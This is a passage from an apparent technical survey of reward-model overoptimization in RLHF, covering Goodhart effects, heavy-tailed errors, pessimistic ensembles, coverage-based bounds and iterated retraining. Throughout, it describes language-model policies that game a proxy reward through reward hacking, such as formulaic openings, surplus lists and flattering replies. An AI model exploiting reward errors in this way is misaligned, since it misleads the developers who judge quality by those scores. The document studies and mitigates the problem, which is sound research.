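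By the exact formula for the penalized policy, f̂ has to overrate a reply with starting probability p by roughly τ log(1/p) to make it about as likely as all the others together. For a one-in-a-million reply and τ = 0.5, that is 6.9 points, which adds only 0.000007 to the average error. Rarer replies need a slightly larger error, but it adds much less to the average.

Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model, and deep learning often does much better than the worst case. They call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy can be catastrophic however small its error, but it also doesn't estimate how likely such a proxy is. It describes the proxy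 in its proof as not particularly natural.

SafeOpt's guarantee also covers the worst case, but only over functions with a limited norm, which excludes narrow spikes. The theorems about reward models allow any spike that the training data would miss. Their pessimistic conclusions result from allowing these spikes, and a realistic limit on what trained networks can get wrong would weaken them.

### How choosing the highest score selects for error

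Picking the highest-scoring option tends to select an overrated one, even when the errors have no pattern. Suppose 100 replies are equally good and f̂ scores each with a random, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest score will be about 0.75 points too high on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even though each estimate was unbiased before the choice.

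Regressional Goodhart is the same effect among options that differ in quality. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true approval and error, which are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, error then accounts for half of the amount by which a high proxy score exceeds the mean. The best-scoring of 1,000 replies has a proxy score about 4.6 above the mean, but its true approval is only about 2.3 above the mean.

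Neither effect makes true approval fall. In the normal example, a reply with a proxy advantage of 4.6 is still better on average than one with an advantage of 3. Random error explains why the proxy overestimates true approval, but not why true approval declines.

A correct statistical model would remove the curse. If f̂(x) is the expected value of f(x) given the data, it already accounts for the chance that x looks good by luck. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process has this property if f was drawn from that process.

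Ordinary reward models lack this property because training fits the single function that makes the observed comparisons most likely. If each reply's score could be set independently, a reply that won its only comparison would get an infinite score. A network shares information between replies, which makes such extremes less likely, but nothing in the usual objective pulls an unfamiliar reply's score back towards the average. A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel can also be overconfident about unfamiliar options, so the two failures are alike in this respect.

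### When extreme errors are too common

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies cases where they are more common. The paper defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. With a heavy-tailed proxy score, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

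In the proof, the policy gives replies that score above t with probability c/t. These replies then contribute at least c to the average score, and when t is large, the change adds almost no divergence. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such replies 0.5% of the time raises the average by more than 5 points with a divergence of 0.07 nats. With replies that score above a million, the same gain requires only 0.00014 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 5 would require at least 12.5 nats.

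If true approval is light-tailed, it hardly changes under such a policy, because nearly all replies come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that the policy is no better than the one it started from. They also prove that if error and true value are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, reducing the penalty τ towards zero raises true value without limit.

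KL divergence fails as a limit under heavy tails because it grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier a reply becomes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases more heavily. The two policies above have KL divergences of 0.07 and 0.00014 nats, but their Rényi divergences of order 2 are about 10 and 17 nats. The theorem limits how far such a policy can inflate the proxy score but doesn't guarantee an increase in true approval.

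Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings with each and 16,000 chatbot-written strings with one of them. The scores of the chatbot-written strings looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They didn't search all possible strings, so they can't rule out heavy tails, but they found no sign of an exploit that would raise the average score substantially with little KL divergence.

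Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, but light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, though they note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Errors that depend on quality

In the example with 10,000 replies, f̂ is wrong only about bad ones, so selecting for error also selects for low quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for replies more than one standard deviation from the mean, but its errors for the rest have a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling reply with a large positive error. They give the limit of true value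 under strong selection as 0, but it should be 1, because selection also favours the better of the middling replies. With either limit, further optimization eventually stops helping.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. If the two are jointly normal, each extra point of proxy score changes expected true value by

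Cov(f, f̂) / Var(f̂)

at every level of optimization. A proxy that helps at the start therefore always helps, so a jointly normal model can't produce a gain that rises and then falls.

Optimization does cause harm in their second case, where true value has an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and worse options tend to have larger errors. The average true value of options scoring above m then falls in proportion to 1/m² for one heavy-tailed error distribution and 1/m³ for a lighter-tailed one, so the lighter tail does more damage. A developer who knows only how the errors are distributed can't tell whether optimization will help, because that also depends on which replies the errors affect.

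### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Developers choose a proxy because it tracks quality in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition on this. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under the starting policy, and it is hackable if a policy that maximizes it can have a lower true reward than the starting policy. The paper rejects a definition based on a uniform limit on the error because, in many realistic cases, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

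One test is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times when cars drive normally. But the policy that maximized it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. In a language-model test that used a large reward model to provide the true score, unrestricted optimization reduced that score from 16.37 to 9.16.

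Their main theorem limits the harm by how far the policy has moved:

(true gain)/s ≥ (1/r) [ (proxy gain)/ŝ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here s and ŝ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy scores under the starting policy. The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's replies. For best-of-n, it is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

In the example with 10,000 replies, the correlation is 0.96, which most developers would consider very good. For n = 10, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.53 points, and the actual gain is 0.78. For n = 100, the guaranteed gain is about zero. For n = 1,000, the theorem allows a loss of up to 1.9 points, and the actual loss is 1.5. A high correlation therefore justifies only limited optimization.

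The theorem suggests penalizing χ² divergence rather than KL divergence. In the language-model test, the best χ² penalty gave a true score of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable optimizer, a fixed proxy that scores outcomes will usually lead to disaster. The paper compares a policy chosen without any information to a capable optimizer pursuing an arbitrary goal. The first does little good or harm. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and stays there. The second may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels of performance.

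Their theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ d(v†, v̄) / p

Here v† is the threshold, v̄ is slightly more than the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and d is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with those probabilities. The quantity p is the highest chance that a capable optimizer could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

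With v† = 0.5 and v̄ = 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used. The number is so large because the developer fixes the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible, and the proxy has to rank a good outcome first among the possible ones in nearly every case.

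The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good gives no information about any other. Anyone who uses a kernel or trains a reward model assumes the opposite. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a value. They argue that p would stay small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But they make this argument only for an extreme case and leave other kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem doesn't settle the central question of how much a trained network can generalize about people's preferences.

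They also prove that some proxy with very little information improves on an uninformed policy if optimization is gentle enough. This fits the early rise in the measured curves, though the theorem doesn't establish how gentle the optimization must be.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, points out that regret does not show whether a system is better or worse than the current one. If the best possible assistant would earn an approval of 4.8, a regret of 1 means an approval of 3.8. That is an improvement if the current assistant earns 3.6 and a loss if it earns 4.5. The researchers propose measuring harm relative to the value people would have if nobody deployed the system. They also object to Fluri and colleagues' use of the worst possible outcome as a reference point, because a system with the wrong goal should do less damage than one trying to cause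 harm.

### The correction that a frozen model lacks

The analogy fails most clearly after the optimizer picks an overrated option. In Bayesian optimization with human ratings, people then rate that option, and each rating equals f(x) plus noise.

In the first example, setting 0.9 had an estimated approval of 3.8 with σ = 0.6, so its upper bound was 5.0. GP-UCB would try it before 0.5, whose upper bound was 4.3. Suppose true approval at 0.9 is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of one point, and the two settings are far enough apart that ratings at one barely change the estimate at the other. After two ratings that average 2.5, the estimate at 0.9 falls to 3.26 and σ to 0.46. Its upper bound is now 4.17, so GP-UCB goes back to 0.5 after giving two users a poor reply.

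A frozen reward model that scores setting 0.9 at 5.0 will give it the same score on every later query, so the developer would release the setting.

Optimism works in the first case because the options with the highest plausible values are tried and rated. GP-UCB's regret bound depends on these ratings, since each one narrows the confidence interval that limits the loss. With a frozen model, the width of the interval gives no information about f̂ − f, so the loss can be the same on every trial.

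Maran and Szepesvári analyse both choosing from fixed data and learning by trial. With fixed data, their bound on the loss depends on the largest standard deviation among all the options, since the highest estimate may belong to the option that the data cover worst. When the learner collects its own data, the loss depends on the uncertainty at the options it tries, which each trial reduces. Training a reward model once and then optimizing it is much closer to choosing from fixed data. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about information also assumes a proxy fixed in advance, and they suggest updating the proxy during use as a possible solution.

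The correction has limits even when people rate every option. It works best on overrated options, because the optimizer tends to select them. An underrated option may never get another trial, which is how the greedy rule got stuck. The correction also comes too late to guarantee safety, since someone has to receive the bad reply first. Standard SafeOpt also keeps a setting certified as safe even after bad ratings.

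Ratings also correct only the model's predictions of whatever people are rating. A learner that asks users for a rating immediately after every reply will keep choosing a setting that they rate highly at the time but regret a week later.

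## Can pessimism or a limit on optimization restore a guarantee?

A frozen reward model never receives the ratings that would correct it, so the developer has to allow for its errors in advance. One way is pessimism, which means scoring each option near the low end of its plausible values, for example by its lower confidence bound, f̂(x) − βσ(x), and choosing the option with the highest score. The other is to limit how far the optimizer may move from replies that people have judged.

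SafeOpt also uses a lower confidence bound, but only to decide which settings it may try. In the first example, with β = 2, setting 0.5 has bounds of 3.5 to 4.3 and setting 0.9 has bounds of 2.6 to 5.0. If the threshold were 2.5, SafeOpt would certify both and try 0.9, because it is more uncertain. A pessimistic optimizer would pick 0.5, because its lower bound is higher. It has no threshold, so if every option is bad, it still picks the one with the highest lower bound.

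### Where the bound has to be right

Suppose the confidence bounds contain f. Let x̂ be the option with the highest lower bound, and x any other option. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − βσ(x̂) ≥ f̂(x) − βσ(x) ≥ f(x) − 2βσ(x)

The pessimistic choice's loss relative to x depends only on the uncertainty at x. If people have rated some good option many times, the pessimistic choice is nearly as good, even if little is known about the other options. Maximizing f̂ instead can lose up to β(σ(x) + σ(x̂)), and x̂ may be an option with little data.

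The first step of the proof needs a valid lower bound at x̂, the option the optimizer picked. An optimizer that searches thousands of replies for the highest lower bound tends to find replies whose bound is too high. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to be valid at the replies the optimizer selects, not just accurate for typical replies.

### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a deduction for policies trained with a KL penalty of weight τ. They replace the reward model's single score with a distribution of possible scores, r, and optimize the effective reward

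−τ log E[ exp(−r/τ) ]

This is the average score after an imaginary adversary has shifted the distribution downwards, with a charge of τ times the KL divergence of the shift. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2τ)

With τ = 1, a reply with a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 scores 4 − 2 = 2. A reply with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5 scores 2.75, so the policy favours it. If τ is above 1.75, the policy favours the first reply instead. A smaller τ lets the policy move further from its starting point and also makes it more pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues use one τ for both purposes for simplicity and note that the two weights could differ.

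Three older rules for combining reward models are special cases of the effective reward. Taking the models' average score is the limit as τ grows, and taking their lowest score is the limit as τ shrinks. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average matches the Gaussian formula if the multiple is 1/(2τ).

The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate with a few models and a small τ. If four models score a reply 5 and the fifth scores it 1, the mean is 4.2 and the estimated variance is 3.2. At τ = 1, the formula gives 2.6 and the exact expression gives 2.5. At τ = 0.25, the formula gives −2.2, far below the lowest score, while the exact expression gives 1.4. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71%.

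A Bayesian derivation in the same paper adds the variance instead of subtracting it, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. If the distribution of scores were the correct posterior, maximizing its mean would give the highest expected approval. Pessimism is useful when the developer doesn't trust the distribution or cares more about avoiding bad replies than about the average. The paper is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty.

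### Reward models that disagree

The usual way to estimate variance is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of this for language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold reward model in place of people. They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement.

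With best-of-n, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

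Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and model size. The reward models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest summarization models, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 replies, they ranked a different reply first more than half the time.

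This disagreement makes an ensemble more useful. In best-of-n summarization, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five pretrained separately.

All the models shared some errors, however. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained on helpfulness data, about half the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and they left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the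 members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A modest shared error can produce such a change. Suppose every member scores replies with lists one point too high, and the members disagree equally about replies with and without lists. A penalty on disagreement then doesn't correct the error, and with τ = 0.4 the share of replies with lists rises from 8% to 51%.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that the members' expected score would produce, and that expected score includes any shared bias. The remaining difference shrinks with the square root of the number of members. Going from 5 to 500 members would cut the random part of the error to a tenth but leave a shared bonus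 for lists intact. Disagreement therefore detects errors that differ between members, but the optimizer can still find the ones they share.

### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

Another approach penalizes unusual replies. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network does this poorly on unusual replies, so its squared error can measure novelty. Their method, "caution", subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score before best-of-n picks a reply. The name contrasts with curiosity, a technique that rewards a learner for finding situations it predicts badly.

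They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions that have a correct answer. The novelty network was trained only on replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n, then 512 | MATH-500: best n, then 512 | BigBench-Hard: best n, then 512 |
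|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The caution penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the reward model was so misleading that using the penalty alone, which favors ordinary replies, worked better than combining the two. A developer could discover this only by checking against correct answers, which aren't available for most advice.

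Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and ignored the required format, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The networks also need careful design. Those that reproduced the features more accurately were worse at selecting answers, because they were also accurate on unusual replies.

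Yu and colleagues prove that, if rewards are linear and several strong conditions hold, the value lost by choosing cautiously instead of picking the best available reply becomes a negligible fraction of the best reply's value as n grows. Outside that setting, nothing ensures that the reward model's errors occur on unusual replies. A familiar kind of flattering reply would get a small penalty no matter how much the reward model overrated it.

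### Staying within the training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea during reinforcement learning. Its reward model has a second output, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the replies it was trained on. If the policy chooses a token with zero predicted probability, the algorithm gives that choice the lowest possible value. It leaves all other values unchanged, whereas a KL penalty discourages every move away from the starting policy, even towards replies that appear many times in the reward model's training data.

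To check that this boundary matters, they compared replies produced during training with replies from the starting policy. When the replies stayed within the boundary, the proxy agreed with a gold model about which reply was better 75.91% of the time, about as often as on its test set. Outside it, agreement fell to 58.10%, not much better than guessing.

The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. The method, BSPO, avoided overoptimization with all three proxies and reached the highest gold scores. Most alternatives, including pessimistic ensembles of four models, still overoptimized. BSPO's gold score also kept rising at KL divergences where the gold score with an ordinary KL penalty had already fallen.

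Dai and colleagues prove that the policy improves at every step until it has the highest reward-model score of any policy within the boundary, but the theorem doesn't limit how wrong those scores are. In the experiments, the proxy still disagreed with the gold model about one pair in four inside the boundary, although many of these may have been close calls. A network's predicted probabilities are also never exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cutoff.

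Familiar tokens can still form a dangerous reply, such as the earlier medical advice without its "don't." If the reward model overrates that reply, the boundary will not stop the policy from choosing it.

### Coverage

It is possible to limit the damage without knowing where the errors are. Let e be the root-mean-square error of f̂ on replies from the starting policy π₀. For a new policy π, define the coverage coefficient C as the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's replies. This is one plus the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

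average |f̂ − f| under π ≤ e√C

If a policy gives some replies far more often than π₀ did, C is large and the reward model's accuracy under π₀ guarantees little. A policy that always gives a reply that π₀ gave one time in a million has C = 1,000,000, so the possible error is 1,000 times e.

In the earlier example with 10,000 replies, ten of them bad and overrated by 5 points, e is 0.158. Best-of-100 has a C of about 50, so the average error can't exceed 1.12 points, and the actual figure is 0.48. Unlike the other estimates, this bound holds whichever replies the optimizer favors. However, it limits only the average error over the policy's replies, not the error on each one.

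Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this inequality into a regret bound for learning from a fixed set of M comparisons. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change adds a χ² penalty. With high probability, and with the right penalty weight, χPO's loss relative to a policy π* is at most of order

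V exp(2R) √( C* log(|Π|/δ) / M )

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, R is the range of true utilities, V is a limit on the range of utilities that the candidate policies imply, and |Π| is the number of candidates.

The coverage condition applies only to π*, so if the data contain enough replies like those of some good policy, χPO will do nearly as well as that policy. Methods without pessimism, such as PPO and DPO, generally need data that cover every policy they might choose, including bad ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had proved a similar pessimistic bound in 2023 for policies that are linear in known features.

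The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both replies in each pair come from the starting policy, and that the candidate policies include the ideal policy for the penalized objective. Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is no longer enough if choices can follow any pattern, including the cycles discussed earlier.

The constants are also enormous. With utilities that span 4 units, V = 4, C* = 2, δ = 0.05 and only 1,000 candidates, the bound falls below one unit after about 2.8 billion comparisons. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't certify any particular assistant.

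### Why the type of penalty matters

KL divergence can be small even when C is very large. The heavy-tail policy described earlier, which gives one-in-a-billion replies 0.5% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats but a C of about 25,000.

Under a KL penalty, a reply can become up to about exp(R/τ) times as likely as it was before optimization, while under a χ² penalty the limit is of order 1 + R/τ. With R = 4 and τ = 0.5, these expressions equal about 2,981 and 9.

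Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four replies, whose true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The starting policy gives A half the time, B and C 0.5% of the time each, and D otherwise. A dataset of 100 comparisons has about a 13% chance of containing neither B nor C, and training may then produce a model that swaps their values. Optimizing against that model with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 produces a policy that gives C 60% of the time and has an average true value of 0.20, lower than the starting policy's 0.255.

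A larger KL penalty does better here. With τ = 0.22, the loss relative to always giving A is about 0.08, but a well-chosen χ² penalty reduces it to about 0.01. The paper also gives a more complex example in which a KL penalty fails at every weight.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to choosing among sampled replies. It proves that every selection method has a case in which it loses at least ¼ e√C* relative to a good policy. For best-of-n, the upper bound on the loss contains the term e√n, which grows without limit as n increases, and in some cases the actual loss grows this way too. Even with the ideal n, the loss can be of order e^(2/3). For e = 0.01, e^(2/3) is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the best possible rate.

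Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, first uses a sample of n replies to calculate a cutoff score. It then goes through the replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. This approximates the policy that a χ² penalty would produce. With the right penalty weight, the loss is guaranteed to be at most of order e√C*, and a larger n doesn't weaken this guarantee.

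In the example with 10,000 replies, a KL penalty with weight τ = 0.1 would produce a policy that gives bad replies 99.8% of the time. A χ² penalty of the same weight (applied to half the divergence, as in the paper) would reduce this to 1.6%, with true approval averaging 4.73. Best-of-20 would do slightly better, at 4.83, but the developer doesn't know in advance the n at which true approval starts to fall.

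Experiments show a similar pattern. With a weak reward model and 8,192 replies per question, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%, with best-of-n very slightly ahead. Huang and colleagues chose the penalty weight that worked best on each task, so a developer without correct answers to check against might get worse results.

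### Setting a budget from the amount of data

The inequality for average error suggests how far a policy may move. If the developer will tolerate an average error of at most t, the policy should satisfy

C ≤ (t/e)²

If f̂ belongs to the right class of functions, e² falls roughly in proportion to 1/M, so the largest permitted C grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. For example, if e = 0.2 with 30,000 comparisons and t = 0.6, C can be at most 9, which allows best-of-17. With 300,000 comparisons, C can be as high as 90, which allows best-of-179. The KL budget rises from 1.9 to 4.2 nats, which fits the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues.

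For a χ² penalty, Huang and colleagues suggest a weight proportional to 1/√M when the developer doesn't know the coverage of any good policy. Ten times as many comparisons would reduce the weight by a factor of about three. The resulting bound is of order C*/√M instead of √(C*/M), so it is weaker when coverage is poor.

Such a budget could also restore a version of the threshold test. If the average proxy score under the new policy is at least h + e√C, average true approval is at least h. In the example, the assistant would need an average proxy score of 3.6 to guarantee an average true approval of at least 3. This test suits the agreeableness dial, where the threshold applies to the average rating at each setting. But comparisons alone don't fix the zero point of the scale, so the developer would also need some ratings.

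It is hard to measure e because a random sample can easily miss the rare errors that account for most of it. In the example with 10,000 replies, e would then appear to be zero and the budget unlimited.

The same problem affects a method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues that predicts the result of a KL penalty before training. The penalized policy only reweights the starting policy's replies, so the developer can apply the weights to a sample of rated replies and estimate the true gain for each τ. In their tests, about 1,000 replies per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in the reward model's own score. The estimates converge more slowly when τ is small, because a few high-scoring replies then receive most of the weight.

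More data won't enlarge the budget once the remaining error comes from the model's form. If e can't fall below 0.1, a tolerance of 0.6 limits C to 36, which allows at most best-of-71. The budget also doesn't account for replies that users rate highly and later regret, because e measures only how well f̂ predicts the ratings.

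## Does asking people again during optimization repair the model?

A frozen reward model keeps its errors because nobody judges the replies that the optimizer finds. In arrangement (d), people do judge them, and the developer retrains the reward model on their answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe one round of this loop:

1. The current policy writes two replies to each prompt in a batch.
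2. People say which reply they prefer.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer optimizes a policy against the new reward model, and that policy writes the replies for the next round.

In the earlier example with 10,000 replies, people who rate 100 replies from the starting policy will probably see none of the ten that f̂ badly overrates. If they instead rate 100 replies selected by best-of-1,000, about 63 will be badly overrated. Finding 63 by sampling from the starting policy would take about 63,000 ratings. The average error is 3.2 points on the selected replies, compared with 0.005 under the starting policy, so training that minimizes average error now has to correct these overestimates.

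Asking people again during optimization corrects the reward model in the same way that GP-UCB is corrected when it tries an overrated setting and people rate it poorly. It also has the same drawback, because the replies that reveal most about the reward model's errors are the ones it overrates most, and these may be the worst replies to send to a real user.

Collecting new ratings can be safer for language models than for spinal stimulators, because the person who judges a reply needn't be the person it is for. A paid rater can read bad advice to stop taking tablets without following it. But raters can only report problems they recognize. To find out whether a conversation leaves people less willing to apologize, or whether they regret it a week later, the developer has to study people who have had that conversation.

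### How much each round helps

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, falling below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances for every method of combining the comparisons. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

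Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of this benefit must come from having more data, since the last reward model trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first one, even though they had the same amount of data. So having people judge the current policy's replies seems to help even without adding more data.

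The developer also has to choose which policy each round starts from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's replies, which gives later rounds fewer different replies to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady gains but still did worse than restarting from the original. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

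### New exploits replace the old ones

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) tested whether a developer could repair a reward model by training it on its known errors. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter language model, wrote replies in counselling conversations. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which AI models score mental health conversations.

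With a frozen reward model, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward model's own score kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a reply that showed such habits with a high-scoring reply to the same prompt that showed none. They added these to the original set of about 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the retrained model again improved on MindEval and then got worse, mostly through different habits.

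This is expected if the optimizer first finds the errors that raise its score most, then turns to others once those are gone. However, the researchers chose the preferred replies using a rule based partly on the old reward model's scores, and they didn't ask the psychologists again. The experiment therefore shows that correcting a list of known errors isn't enough, but a round of new human judgments might do better.

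Dynalize corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's replies, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and proposes at most one new penalty. Another model checks every reply against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 from the reply's score for each habit it finds.

| Task and benchmark | Training signal | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
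|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing, EQ-Bench | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing, EQ-Bench | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that proposed the penalties also produced the MindEval scores in the table, which could have favoured Dynalize. But Dynalize had a similar advantage when a different model, Kimi K3, was the judge, with final scores of 4.06 and 3.54. A greater limitation is that Dynalize detects only habits that recur across several replies, so it would probably miss a rare but dangerous piece of advice. It also relies on a language model to decide which habits are bad, so it misses any that the model doesn't recognise as bad.

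A repair may also fail if later optimization goes further than the developer went when making it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses people's preferences to correct a proxy. In most of its simulations, new policies trained on the corrected proxy did nearly as well as possible. In a simulation of blood-glucose control, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

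### When the policy supplies the training data

In iterated training, the policy influences its own future reward model, because its replies become the next training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what an optimizer would do if it took this influence into account. It would add a correction to each reply's score. In a simplified version with numerical ratings, the correction is proportional to

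−( f̂(y) − f(y) ) ‖∇f̂(y)‖²

where the last factor measures how strongly one training step on reply y changes that reply's own score. The correction is negative when the reward model overrates the reply, so a far-sighted optimizer would avoid replies whose scores are due to fall.

Ordinary training leaves this term out. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits an error and retraining on the resulting replies reinforces it. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the ordinary loop moved towards the best option and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it and stayed there.

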